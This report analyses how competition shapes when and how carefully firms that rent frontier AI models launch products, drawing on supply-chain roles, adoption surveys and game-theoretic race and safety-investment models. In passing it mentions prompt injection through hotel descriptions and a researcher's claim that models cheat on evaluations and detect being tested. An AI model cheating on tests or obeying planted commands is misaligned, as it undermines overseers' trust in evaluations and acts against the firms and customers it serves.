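# Competitive Pressure on Companies That Deploy Frontier AI Models but Do Not Build Them

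## Companies that build products on other firms' AI models

A handful of companies train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, and many thousands of others sell products and services built on them. A bank's help desk, a recruiter's CV sorter and a newspaper's archive search may all use the same model, though none of the three businesses helped train it. In this report, a model provider is a company that trains a frontier model and sells access to it, and a deploying firm is a company that builds a product or service on a model it did not train.

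The split between companies that build AI models and those that only deploy them is mostly economic. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, points out that training a large model, like mining or heavy manufacturing, takes a lot of capital and is most profitable at large scale, so only a few companies can sustain it. The rest pay to use those companies' models. One result is that much of the public uses AI indirectly. Miriam Vogel, who runs the organisation EqualAI, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that most people deal with AI through banks, social media platforms, news organisations and other companies that deploy it. That may overstate the deploying firms' share, since the providers' own chatbots have enormous audiences, but the share is clearly large.

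### One booking assistant, three companies

Take an assistant on a travel agency's website that answers questions about trips and can book, change and refund them.

The model provider trained the model, chose its training data, and decided which requests it should refuse and what customers may do under the terms of use. It sells access through an API (application programming interface), which lets another company's software send text to the model and receive text back. The provider can check that traffic for abuse, cut a customer off, or retire a version of the model when it chooses. However, it usually cannot tell whether an answer was right. For example, if a reply promises free cancellation, the provider cannot tell from the traffic whether the company using the model offers it.

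A software firm turns the model into a product. It writes the standing instructions sent to the model with every customer message, connects data such as fares and cancellation terms, and supplies tools for searching, booking and paying out refunds. These tools make the assistant an agent, an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions. The firm also adds guardrails, which are filters, permission limits or instructions that block unwanted behaviour, such as a rule that a person must approve any refund above £200. The firm can read its own instructions and logs, but it cannot inspect the provider's training data or say with any confidence why the model misread a date. If it has two hundred agencies as clients, it knows each of them only slightly.

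The agency offers the assistant to customers. Its technical control may be limited to one settings page, but it knows things the other two companies don't, such as that half its customers are over seventy, or that a missed ferry on a particular island means two nights in a hotel. It also receives the complaints. It usually cannot read the software firm's instructions, and it may not know whose model it is using.

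The software firm and the agency are both deploying firms, but the roles can be divided more finely. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, separates model providers, fine-tuners (who train a finished model further on their own examples), integrators and deployers. The Act gives "provider" and "deployer" their own legal meanings. Teichmann proposes that those who train a model carry duties of transparency and safety, while those who adapt or deploy it manage the risks of the particular setting. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* adds hosting services, which run models for others. It deals mainly with open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The provider of an open model sees even less of how it is used, because a software firm that runs the model on its own machines sends the provider no traffic.

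Responsibilities can easily go unmet in a chain like this. Partnership on AI attributes this to differences in incentives, awareness and control, and adds that sparse documentation can make it worse. In the booking example, each company makes a reasonable assumption, but all three assumptions can be false. The provider assumes that the software firm tested the refund tool, the software firm assumes that the agency set a refund limit, and the agency assumes that a product on sale must have passed some test.

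Brown notes that customer-facing companies, which may be small, may lack the "power, access or capability" to deal with every risk, and so need a way to send problems back along the chain to whoever can fix them. An agency that catches its assistant misquoting visa rules can file a support ticket, and the software firm can patch the instructions. Only the provider can change the model, but a problem with one agency's visa rules matters very little to it.

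### Safety work at the point of use

Five safety tasks have to wait until there is a product, because they concern the product and not the model.

1. Testing in context. A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a system behaves harmfully in the setting where it will be used. For the booking assistant that means running the whole thing, with its real instructions, data and tools, against the customers it will meet: confused ones, angry ones, and a few who want to talk it into a refund.
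2. Limiting permissions. Somebody decides which tools the assistant may use, up to what amount of money, and which actions wait for a person.
3. Monitoring. Somebody reads a sample of conversations and watches simple counts, such as refunds per day, so that a fault shows up before the bank statement does.
4. Responding to incidents. This takes an off switch, a person with the authority to use it on a Sunday night, and a way to find and repay the customers who lost out.
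5. Retesting when the provider changes the model. Instructions that worked on the old version may work differently on the new one. The deploying firm has changed nothing and yet has a different product.

A person who tests, limits and monitors an AI system in use is a safety engineer, whatever the job title.

The provider's testing isn't enough, partly because it looks for other harms. Outside testers of frontier models probe for dangers such as hacking or help with bioweapons, and some of them told Axios that they now get days for work that used to get weeks. Even unlimited time would not help a travel agency that builds on the model much, because whether a £400 refund is a mistake depends on the agency's cancellation terms, and nobody can write a test for that without having the terms.

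The parts that the software firm adds introduce new faults. If an assistant reads hotel descriptions, a hotelier can include a sentence that the model treats as a command, a technique security researchers call prompt injection. The provider tested the model without hotel descriptions. Errors also accumulate over a long task. If an assistant gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps fail independently, it completes a ten-step booking without error only about 90% of the time (0.99^10).

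Testing can also miss failures that are rare but add up at high volume. If the software firm runs 1,000 test conversations and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level (roughly three divided by the number of tests). At 50,000 conversations a month, that would be 150 failures. This estimate holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones and the model behaves the same way in both. The second condition is becoming harder to rely on. Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios that models cheat on evaluations more than they used to and are learning to tell when they are being evaluated.

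### Platforms, start-ups and ordinary businesses

Deploying firms differ widely in how much of this work they can do. A large platform, such as a social network or a big bank, has security staff, lawyers and often full-time AI testers, and its contract is large enough that the provider responds to its concerns. A software start-up has good engineers who could, in principle, carry out all five tasks, but each week of testing uses up a week of its limited funding from investors. An ordinary business, such as the travel agency, buys a finished tool and has no engineers to assign to it. It can choose the seller carefully, set whatever limits the tool's settings allow, listen to complaints and switch the tool off.

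Ordinary businesses are almost certainly the largest group. In June 2026, the UK's Office for National Statistics found that free software and purchased software were the most common ways for firms to adopt AI.

Any of these firms can be a fast follower, a deploying firm that releases an AI feature soon after a rival does. A platform follows when a competitor's assistant makes the news, and a travel agency follows when a nearby agency adds a chat window. The follower can copy the feature it sees, but the rival's safety work is mostly hidden, including its test results, its permission limits and the months of mistakes it has already corrected. Partnership on AI distinguishes misuse, which is intentional, from reckless use, which stems from "misguided or uninformed actions". A fast follower that gets into trouble will nearly always be a case of reckless use.

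### How many firms use AI, and how many deploy it

Official surveys put the share of businesses that use AI between a fifth and a third. In the United States it rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey. Use varies with firm size but does not rise steadily with it. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) averages the six surveys up to the same date and reports 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees, 21.1% for those with five to nine, and 23.3% for the smallest. Use varies at least as much by sector. In May, 39.7% of businesses in the information sector and around 14% in retail used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

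In the UK, the ONS found that AI use among firms with ten or more employees rose from about 12% in late 2023 to about 35% in June 2026. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), based on 3,503 telephone interviews with businesses, found that use doubled within a year, from 16% to 32% (Ingham, 2026, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*). In the EU, 20% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, and The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* gives a range from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark.

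Other estimates are far higher. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms use AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a survey by the consultancy McKinsey that puts the figure at nearly nine in ten, but more than a third of the respondents work at organisations with over a billion dollars in revenue. It also cites a figure of 55.9% for September 2026 from Ramp, a company that handles business spending and can see which of its customers pay for AI. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) notes that such payment data miss free tools and AI features inside other software, and the travel agency uses a feature of the second kind.

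The wording of a survey question can change the answer considerably. The ONS reports that 49% of firms with 250 or more employees use AI, while the *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) puts the figure at 82% of large firms, counting only those that handle digitised data. In the US, the Census Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence", the term that a presidential order prescribes for AI, since 19 October 2026, and the share of businesses that do not know whether they use it has risen to 13.9%. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) stresses that nobody has shown the new wording to be the cause. Still, the early October figures are safer to use.

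These figures all measure AI use, so they include firms whose staff draft emails with a chatbot but which offer customers no AI product. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 57% of AI-using firms used it in three or fewer business functions, and that workers sometimes use it where the firm has not formally adopted it. The closest figure to a count of deploying firms comes from the ONS, which found that about 31% of AI-using businesses with fewer than ten staff use it to provide or personalise products or services. Since 28% of businesses that size use AI, this is roughly 9% of all businesses that size, and some of those will be using it only for low-risk tasks such as tailoring a newsletter.

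Figures for agents are older and smaller. For the 2025 wave of DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, a UK government telephone survey, interviewers called 3,500 businesses between February and May. Agents were the least used AI technology among adopters, according to Technopolis Group, which helped run the survey. Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026) puts the share of adopters using agents at 7%. Since 16% of businesses used AI at the time, about 1% of UK businesses used agents. The share is very probably higher now.

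Another ONS result bears indirectly on safety. Around 18% of firms with 100 to 249 employees said that a lack of expertise had prevented or delayed their adoption of AI. The question does not count firms that lacked the expertise but adopted AI anyway, perhaps because a rival already had.

People disagree about whether competition makes these firms more or less careful. It may push them to launch before anyone has done the five tasks, or it may make careless launches so damaging to a firm that firms slow down voluntarily. Either way, it is unclear whether the provider's tools, technical standards, outside audits, insurance or the threat of paying damages can substitute for the expertise these firms lack.

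## The view that competition makes deploying firms launch too early

Suppose two software firms are about to sell booking assistants to travel agencies, and the engineers at both would like three more months to test the refund tool. If both firms waited, neither would lose customers to the other, and both would launch a better product. But each firm knows that if it waits and its rival doesn't, the rival will sign up the agencies first, so both launch now. On this view, firms launch early even when they understand the risk and would happily agree to wait.

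Economists call this a race to the bottom, in which rivals all launch earlier or less safely than they would if they could agree to wait. Whether it happens should depend on what a firm gains by going first, what it loses if the product proves faulty, and what it could learn by waiting. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) puts these quantities into a model small enough to work through by hand.

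### A model of when to launch

Two identical firms each have an AI product that is unsafe with probability λ and otherwise safe, and neither firm knows which. Each firm can launch in period 1, or wait and decide in period 2. All amounts are multiples of the profit that a safe product earns per period for a firm that has the market to itself, which is set to 1. An unsafe product causes an accident in the period when the firm launches it. If the firm launches it in period 1, it withdraws the product after the accident and does no further harm.

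The accident costs society D, but the firm pays only its liability, L, which may be much less. The firm also doesn't capture the full benefit of a safe product, because customers gain C beyond what they pay. For a firm with no rivals, these two effects cancel out exactly when L = D/(1 + C). For example, if customers gain as much as the firm earns, the firm should pay for half the harm.

A firm that waits spends period 1 beta testing its product before public release. The test never raises a false alarm, and it catches an unsafe product with probability β. A clean result lowers the chance that the product is unsafe from λ to λ(1 − β)/(1 − βλ), but it doesn't prove the product is safe. If 55% of products are unsafe and the test catches half of those, a clean result lowers the risk to 38%.

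Two more parameters describe the rivalry between the firms. If one firm launches alone in period 1 and its product proves safe, it keeps a share k of the market in period 2 after the other firm enters. This share is more than half, and the excess, k − ½, is the first-mover advantage. The second parameter, ρ, is the correlation between the two products' faults. It is 0 when the faults are independent and 1 when the products are either both safe or both unsafe. If both firms launch in the same period, they split the market and the resulting profit or liability equally.

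The case of a perfect test (β = 1) shows most clearly what competition does. Launching untested earns (1 − λ) − λL on average in the first period. If this is positive, both firms launch at once, and they would do the same if they could coordinate. If it is negative, the two firms together do best by waiting, since the test will tell them everything that a launch would. Against this expected loss, each firm weighs the gain from getting in ahead of the other, which is the first-mover advantage times the probability that both products are safe (and times a weight, δ, for how much period 2 matters). Three things can then happen:

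- If the gain is larger than the loss, each firm launches early whatever the other does.
- If the gain is between half the loss and the whole of it, each firm launches early only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call the result a race driven by fear of missing out.
- If the gain is less than half the loss, both firms wait.

The half appears because two firms that launch together share the market, so each bears only half the expected loss. A firm therefore expects to lose less from launching early if its rival does too.

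### Two booking assistants in pounds

Say that serving the whole market with a safe assistant earns £1 million per period, and an unsafe one costs its maker £1 million. Of such products, 55% are unsafe, testing catches every fault, the two periods count equally, and a firm that gets in first keeps 80% of the market. Launching untested then loses £100,000 on average. The payoff formulas of Choi and colleagues give these expected profits for one firm:

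| | Independent faults (ρ = 0) | Fully shared faults (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms wait | £349,000 | £225,000 |
| Both launch early | £299,000 | £175,000 |
| It launches early, its rival waits | £310,000 | £260,000 |
| It waits, its rival launches early | £288,000 | £90,000 |

With fully shared faults, a firm does better by launching early whatever its rival does. It gets £260,000 instead of £225,000 if the rival waits, and £175,000 instead of £90,000 if the rival also launches early. Both firms therefore launch early, and each ends up £50,000 worse off than if both had waited. The public faces a 55% risk of an accident that testing would certainly have prevented.

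If the firms' faults are independent, each firm does better to wait if its rival waits and to launch if its rival launches. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm believes about the other. A rumour that the rival is about to launch could be enough to make both launch, which is the worse outcome. In this example, once the correlation between the firms' faults reaches about 0.53, each firm does better to launch whatever its rival does.

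Shared faults make firms hurry more. When faults are independent, a firm with a safe product has a 55% chance of seeing its rival's product fail, which would leave it the whole market however late it launched. With fully shared faults, the rival's product is always safe too, so the head start always matters.

### When firms hang back

Real tests miss some faults, so you can learn from a rival's launch. If the rival's product resembles yours, you may prefer to let it launch first and see what goes wrong in its first few months in public. Choi and colleagues analyze this general case with L and δ both set to 1 and λ above one half, and they find three regimes as the risk of a fault rises.

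In the race-to-the-bottom regime, both firms launch early although their joint profits would be higher if neither did. In the insufficient-entry regime, joint profits would be highest if both launched early and learned from it, but one or both hold back, mostly in the hope of learning at the other's expense. In the no-distortion regime, which begins at a risk of about 73%, neither firm launches early, and neither would if they coordinated.

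Firms race rather than hang back only if the first mover's share of the market, k, exceeds λ/(2(1 − λ)), where λ is the share of products that are unsafe. That threshold is 61% of the market when 55% of products are unsafe and 75% when 60% are. When more than two thirds are unsafe, no first-mover share is large enough. These thresholds mark where a problem can arise, but whether it does also depends on the quality of testing and the correlation. They also assume that firms facing two stable outcomes settle on the better one. Without that assumption, races driven by fear of missing out occur in far more cases, including some in the insufficient-entry regime.

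"Insufficient" refers to the firms' profits. If an accident does enough damage to society, and the two periods count about equally, society does best when nobody launches early, so firms that wait benefit everyone else. Liability can align the firms' joint interest with society's, but it doesn't end a race on its own, because each firm still wants to launch before the other.

Better testing doesn't reliably make a race less likely. Over most of the range, improving the test makes a race more likely at first, then less likely. A good test makes waiting more valuable to the two firms together, but a firm that fears losing the market may launch early anyway.

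### More firms, less safety

Firms in this model choose only when to launch, but real firms also choose how much to spend on safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies the choice about safety for companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the company down. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

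They also find a critical market size above which companies race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. In an account from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. Extra resources for each company always speed up the race, but their effect on risk reverses at the critical size, and in a market with few companies they can make the outcome safer. A company can also reduce risk by convincingly committing to go slowly, because its rivals should respond by slowing down too. Tsoy, however, finds that competition can make deploying firms more careful.

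Such a commitment only works if others can see it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two developers who each want to stop once the danger is high enough, but only if the other stops too. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point. If the news is delayed, each would rather stop second, and the race goes on too long. If the delay is very long, the race may never end. Distrust has a similar effect. In one version of the model, every equilibrium ends in disaster when each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival is the kind that never stops.

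### What carries over to firms that rent their models

All three models are about developers, and some of their assumptions don't fit a firm that builds on someone else's model.

The Chicago model's split between speed and safety applies well to deploying firms, since a start-up's testing and development draw on the same limited funding. The negative-value race is a poor fit because it requires an accident to hurt companies that stayed out as much as the one that caused it. If one firm's assistant pays refunds to the wrong people, a rival that stayed out of the market loses nothing, or at most suffers some of the bad publicity. A deploying firm that expects to lose money by entering can therefore stay out.

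In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so their results don't apply directly to deploying firms. Their point about visibility does apply, and the problem may be even more serious for these firms. From outside, a firm that has delayed its launch for testing looks the same as one that is slow or about to launch. In the independent-faults column of the table, waiting is the better choice only for a firm that believes its rival is waiting, and deploying firms have little basis for that belief.

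Some parts of Choi and colleagues' model fit AI deployment better than others. A chat assistant is easy to withdraw because its maker can switch it off in a minute, though nobody can recall leaked data or easily recover a refund already paid. The assumption that one period in public reveals whether a product is safe is much too optimistic, since a fault that shows up in one conversation in a thousand can go unnoticed for months.

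A 55% chance of a fault serious enough to wipe out a period's profit also seems too high for most products. But launching untested loses money in the first period whenever λ exceeds 1/(1 + L), so if an accident costs a firm nine times what it earns in a period, any risk above 10% is enough. A firm that expects to pay almost nothing for its accidents profits from launching straight away, and it will do so with or without rivals.

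The same goes for a firm that can't test. When the two periods count equally, a firm with no rivals never waits to test if its test would catch fewer than half of unsafe products. It launches at once or not at all, because it learns much more by launching. Many ordinary businesses that deploy AI have nobody to run a test, so their β is probably close to zero. In this model, then, competition mainly harms firms that could test properly but skip the test.

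Correlation may fit deploying firms even better than developers. Choi and colleagues include correlation because most AI systems descend from a small set of models. Two firms that rent from the same provider share the model itself, while two developers share methods and perhaps data. If the shared model misreads dates written in the American order, both firms' booking assistants misread them. In a Harris Poll survey of 900 chief executives reported in Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026), 76% said their company depended too much on too few AI vendors.

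Going by the table, this should push rivals towards the unconditional race, but the correlation is only partial because each firm's instructions, data and tools have their own faults. When thousands of companies already use a model, many of its shared faults are also known before a fast follower launches. The correlation is therefore probably highest in the first weeks after a provider releases a model, so a race would be most likely then.

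### How the pressure travels downstream

Model providers partly determine how quickly deploying firms launch. When a provider releases a model with a new ability, all its customers can usually start building on it at about the same time, and each knows that the others can too. Snap, for instance, used OpenAI's technology to add its My AI chatbot to Snapchat about three months after ChatGPT appeared. Frequent releases also make long testing less worthwhile. A firm that tests for three months may finish just as the provider announces a better model, and must then either launch a product that looks dated or start testing again. If the provider retires the old model, the firm must switch by the provider's deadline, whether or not it has retested.

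Copying adds to the pressure to launch early. A competitor can rent a similar model and reproduce a feature it has seen, so a firm with a good idea can't count on having it to itself during testing.

Chief executives also face pressure from the people they answer to. In *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), a Boston Consulting Group survey that included 640 chief executives, half of them said their job stability depended on getting AI right. The World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026) reports that, in the same survey, more than half of the executives below chief executive think the chief executive or the board should resign if the company loses market share through an inadequate AI strategy. In the Dataiku survey, 72% of American chief executives said their boards were pressing for measurable results from AI, up from 61% a year earlier.

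A chief executive whose board dismisses people over lost market share may gain more from a head start than the company does. The model leaves out this incentive because it assumes that each firm maximises profit, but the incentive would make races more likely than the table indicates.

### What executives say about falling behind

Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026) has the survey result closest to this mechanism. Of 3,700 business and IT decision makers, 67% had felt pressure to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven called the concerns "extreme" and said the company had overridden them to keep pace with competitors and internal demand. Because the answer combines competitors with internal demand, it isn't clear how much of the pressure came from rivals. Trend Micro sells AI security products, so it benefits if customers believe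 others are careless.

Technology chiefs describe something similar. IBM (2026) reports that 80% of those it surveyed had orders from their chief executive to transform the company with AI, while 11% felt fully ready for the number of agents they expected to deploy within a year. In 77% of organisations, adoption was outpacing the ability to govern it. CIO Dive, citing the same study of 2,000 executives, adds that 70% said teams were deploying AI faster than the IT department could track. IBM, which sells software and advice for this problem, paid for the study through its own think tank.

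Surveys that directly ask about fear disagree. Cisco's *How CEOs see AI in 2026* reports that 65% of 2,500 chief executives fear missing out on opportunities because their business invests too little. In Dataiku's survey, 65% worry more about investing too much and 35% about investing too little. The questions differ, since Dataiku made people choose between two worries that a person can have at the same time. The sponsors may also have a commercial interest in their results. Cisco sells the equipment on which AI runs, and Dataiku sells a platform for working with many AI vendors at once, which appeals to buyers who are afraid of committing to the wrong one.

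BCG asked chief executives which of several statements best described how they felt about investing in AI. In the UK, 26% chose being under pressure to act or risk falling behind, compared with 23% in the US, 8% in Greater China and 3% in India. In every region, more of them chose being confident that AI would pay off. BCG sells advice on adopting AI and has an interest in confident clients, but the result suggests that fear is the main motive for only a minority. This is consistent with IBM's 2025 survey of chief executives, as reported by IT-Online, in which 64% said the risk of falling behind drives them to invest in some technologies before they understand the value, but only 37% put being fast ahead of being right.

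Most of these questions concern investment, and a company can invest heavily in AI while launching nothing. The surveys also leave out small fast followers, since Dataiku's companies all have revenue above $500 million and BCG's start at $100 million. Two Dataiku figures on deployment are perhaps the most telling. The share of chief executives confident about deploying agents at scale fell from 41% to 31% in a year, and 83% still planned to have agents in full production in 2026. But 51% had already delayed AI projects because of uncertainty about regulation, so companies can postpone launches when they have a reason.

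### How much a head start is worth

The most obvious weakness in the case for a race is that deploying firms have less to gain from moving first than developers do. Developers can hope that users' corrections will improve the model, that a better model will help write its successor, and that the cost of training will keep newcomers out. A firm that rents its model has no successor to train, and its rivals can quickly rent the same model. It may collect useful data from its customers, but Choi and colleagues themselves cite Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, who argue that such data give less of a lead when others can get similar data or when learning soon levels off.

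In the worked example with fully shared faults, a firm will launch early regardless of its rival only if it expects to keep more than about 72% of the market. Between 61% and 72%, a race can start only if a firm fears being left behind, and below 61% both firms wait. It seems unlikely that a travel agency could keep a 72% share by adding a chat window a month before a competitor.

By contrast, once the software firm that supplies the agencies has connected its assistant to two hundred booking systems and trained the staff, its clients won't switch for a slightly better product. Choi and colleagues count these switching costs among the sources of first-mover advantage, and unlike the others they don't depend on owning a model. The race is therefore most plausible among firms that sell AI software to other businesses on long contracts, and least plausible where customers can easily change supplier.

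A small lead can also be enough if an early launch costs little. If the risk of a fault in the example is 51% instead of 55%, a firm that launches without testing loses only £20,000 on average. With fully shared faults, a firm that expects to keep just over 54% of the market will then launch early whatever its rival does. The decision depends on the size of the lead compared with the expected loss, which is small for a firm that pays for few of its accidents. Price competition may add to the pressure to launch early. When Choi and colleagues let rivalry cut profits slightly, the range in which both firms race grew in the part of the race regime that they examined. Firms selling near-identical products built on the same model would presumably compete hard on price.

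### Whether followers can learn from a rival's accidents

A follower also has reason to wait because the leader may have the accident first. This matters a good deal in the model. For example, a firm that does no testing might have a 55% risk of a fault and a correlation of 0.5 with its rival. If the rival launches and its product proves safe, the firm's own risk falls to 27.5%, which is lower than the 38% it would reach by passing a test that catches half of all faults. If the rival's product fails, the firm's risk rises to 77.5% and it stays out. So the firms with the weakest testing gain the most from letting someone else go first, which is nearly the opposite of the race argument's prediction.

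However, in the model the follower learns for certain whether the leader's product was safe, without having to investigate. A real follower sees a news story or nothing at all. If a rival's assistant has refunded the wrong customers, the fault may be in the rented model, which the follower also uses, or in the rival's own refund tool. To find out which, a safety engineer has to try to reproduce the failure on the follower's own system. A firm without a safety engineer may decide that the rival was sloppy and carry on, or it may panic and cancel a sound product. A lack of reported failures is even harder to interpret. Three months without one may mean that the rival's product is safe, that few people use it, or that the rival settled complaints privately.

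A firm needs no expertise to profit from waiting for its rival to fail. When faults are independent and being first brings no advantage, it can hold back in the hope that the rival's failure will leave it the whole market. This works only if customers blame the rival and not AI assistants in general.

Firms with good testers can work out what a rival's accident means, but they have little to learn from watching when their own tests are more informative than the rival's record. Choi and colleagues show that in this case a rival's launch makes a firm more eager to launch too. A firm with poor testing has more reason to wait and watch, but it often has nobody who can interpret what it sees.

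## The view that competition makes deploying firms more careful

A travel agency with no local rivals can keep its customers even if its AI assistant misquotes cancellation terms, because they have nowhere else to go. If four other agencies sell the same trips, each mistake can send a customer to one of them. On this view, competition makes accidents more expensive for a firm, so firms with rivals take more care. This argument is about how much a firm spends on preventing accidents once it uses AI, whereas the race argument is mostly about when it launches.

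Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works this out for a market with one model provider and several competing firms that rent its model. Tsoy's own example happens to be travel agencies, whose chatbots may give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. AI makes each firm cheaper to run but also causes accidents, and only the deploying firms pay for these, through fines or a damaged reputation. The provider and the firms move in this order:

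1. The provider enters the market and decides how much to invest in making its model safe.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much more to invest in making its own version of the model safe.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and prices settle where customers buy all of it.

In step 2, each firm and the provider divide what they gain from the deal according to their bargaining power, taking everyone else's deals as given. The provider pays nothing when an accident happens. But a safer model is worth more to the firms, so the provider can charge more for it.

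### How much safety a firm buys

Safety investment here means collecting examples of good and bad behaviour and training the model on them. Tsoy shows that the results are much the same for any spending that reduces accidents with diminishing returns, so safety investment could also include testing and monitoring.

A firm's cost per sale is a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β. Some of these letters had other meanings in Choi and colleagues' model. Here they mean:

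- k is the number of safety examples the firm adds, which is its investment.
- n is the number the provider has used, counted so that n = 1 means it added none.
- ρ, between 0 and 1, is how well the provider's general examples carry over to the firm's own business.
- a is the cost per sale that would remain even with perfect training.
- b is the accident cost per sale that training can reduce.
- β is how quickly accidents become rarer as examples accumulate.

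The decision also depends on λ, the price of one example, including the training, and A, the profit the firm gains for each unit reduction in its cost per sale.

The firm wants to minimise the sum of its avoidable accident losses, Ab/(k + n^ρ)^β, and its spending, λk. One more example reduces the losses by βbA/(k + n^ρ)^(1+β) and costs λ. The firm keeps adding examples until these are equal, which happens when k + n^ρ reaches

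k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

This is the firm's safety target. The provider has already supplied n^ρ of it, so the firm adds the rest, or nothing if the provider has supplied enough:

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ).

Suppose the target is equivalent to 2,000 of the firm's own examples. The provider has used 10,000 examples, which are worth 1,000 of the firm's (ρ = 0.75), so the firm adds 1,000. If the provider instead uses 20,000, worth 1,682, the firm adds only 318 and the assistant is exactly as safe as before. The assistant becomes safer only if the provider uses more than about 25,000 examples, at which point the firm adds none.

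### Why rivals spend more than a cartel would

Competition enters through A. For m firms,

A = 2(2 + γ(m − 2))Mq* / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1))).

M is the number of customers, and q* is how much each customer buys from each firm when the AI works perfectly. γ is how substitutable the firms' products are. It is near 0 when the products have little in common and near 1 when customers hardly care which one they get.

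A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more, and part of its gain comes from its rivals' profits. The firm counts that part when it decides how much to spend on preventing accidents, even though it only moves profit from one firm to another within the industry. About 25p of every £1 gained comes from the rival when there are two firms and a substitutability of 0.5, rising to about 73p from rivals with five firms and a substitutability of 0.8.

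To find the level of safety that maximises the total profit of the provider and all the firms, Tsoy replaces A with a smaller number, 2Mq*/(2 + γ(m − 1)). For the level that maximises market welfare, which adds customers' benefit from what they buy, the number is (3 + γ(m − 1))Mq*/(2 + γ(m − 1)). In the two-firm market, the three values are 1.07 for the firms' own choice, 0.80 for industry profit and 1.40 for welfare, all in multiples of Mq*. In the five-firm market they are 1.41, 0.38 and 1.19. If β = 1, the target grows with the square root of these values. Holding q* fixed, the firms' target then compares with the other levels as follows:

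| Firms' target compared with | Two firms, substitutability 0.5 | Five firms, substitutability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The level that maximises industry profit | 15% above | 91% above |
| The level that maximises market welfare | 13% below | 9% above |
| The welfare level, counting harm to customers | 33% below | 20% below |

The first row supports this view most strongly. Competing agencies spend more on safety than they would if they formed a cartel, and nearly twice as much in the five-firm market. The second row gives more mixed support, because two rivals never exceed the welfare level, however similar their products are, and three exceed it only if substitutability is above about 0.78.

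Market welfare also leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers. Tsoy adds this harm in an extension, and the third row shows the result when each avoidable accident does customers as much uncompensated harm as it costs the firm. The five firms fall short once that harm exceeds about 22% of the firm's own cost. An agency may stay under that figure if its assistant misquotes a fare and it refunds the difference, but it won't if the assistant gets a visa rule wrong and a family misses its holiday. Harm that no training can prevent has the opposite effect, because safer firms have lower costs and sell more, and some of the extra sales also end in accidents.

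### Why the provider may spend too little

The provider's safety work benefits every firm, so the industry would like the provider to do a lot of it. But the provider pays for this work before the bargaining starts, and it gets back only part of what the work is worth.

Suppose the provider and the firms have equal bargaining power, the firms pay a subscription, and ρ is 0.5. As long as the firms are still adding their own examples, the provider collects a quarter as many examples as would maximise industry profit. Charging by the token, the small unit of text in which providers usually bill, widens the shortfall because the fee raises a firm's cost on every sale. The provider then collects 22% of the profit-maximising number in the two-firm market and 13% in the five-firm market. Together the firms would be willing to pay for more, but each bargains alone, and whatever one firm pays for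 also makes the model safer for its rivals.

As long as the firms keep making up this shortfall, the total stays at k_m and no one is less safe. The shortfall still wastes money, because five firms each collect examples that the provider could have collected once. If the firms add nothing, the customers get only as much safety as the provider chose to supply.

Tsoy argues that replacing the assumed single provider with rivals would lower the fees but leave safety investment unchanged, as long as switching between providers is difficult. Switching does seem to be difficult. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of those whose company had replaced the model in a working product within the past year, 70% said it took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 13% said it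 took almost no effort.

### How more competition can still lower safety

The table compares targets within each market. From the first market to the second, each firm's safety target falls by 20%, with β = 1 and everything else unchanged, because five firms have to share the customers and charge them less. Each firm's sales fall by about half, so it must spread the cost of safety work over fewer sales at thinner margins.

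That means about 25% more avoidable accidents per sale. Since lower prices also raise total sales by a fifth, total avoidable accidents rise by about half. Most of this comes from having more firms. Going from two to five lowers the target by 17% even if their products stay equally distinct.

Firms in a highly competitive market can spend more on safety than they would as a cartel, but still less than firms in a less competitive market. Tsoy finds two exceptions, in which more competition can increase safety. Once products are similar, making them more similar can raise the safety target again. And when there are enough firms, the model provider earns so much from a safer model that it takes over the safety work, and total safety then rises with each additional firm.

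The firms in Tsoy's model choose how much to sell and let prices adjust, whereas most software firms set their prices directly. Competing on price probably reduces profits more, but it also lets a firm with lower costs take more of its rivals' business, so the overall effect is unclear.

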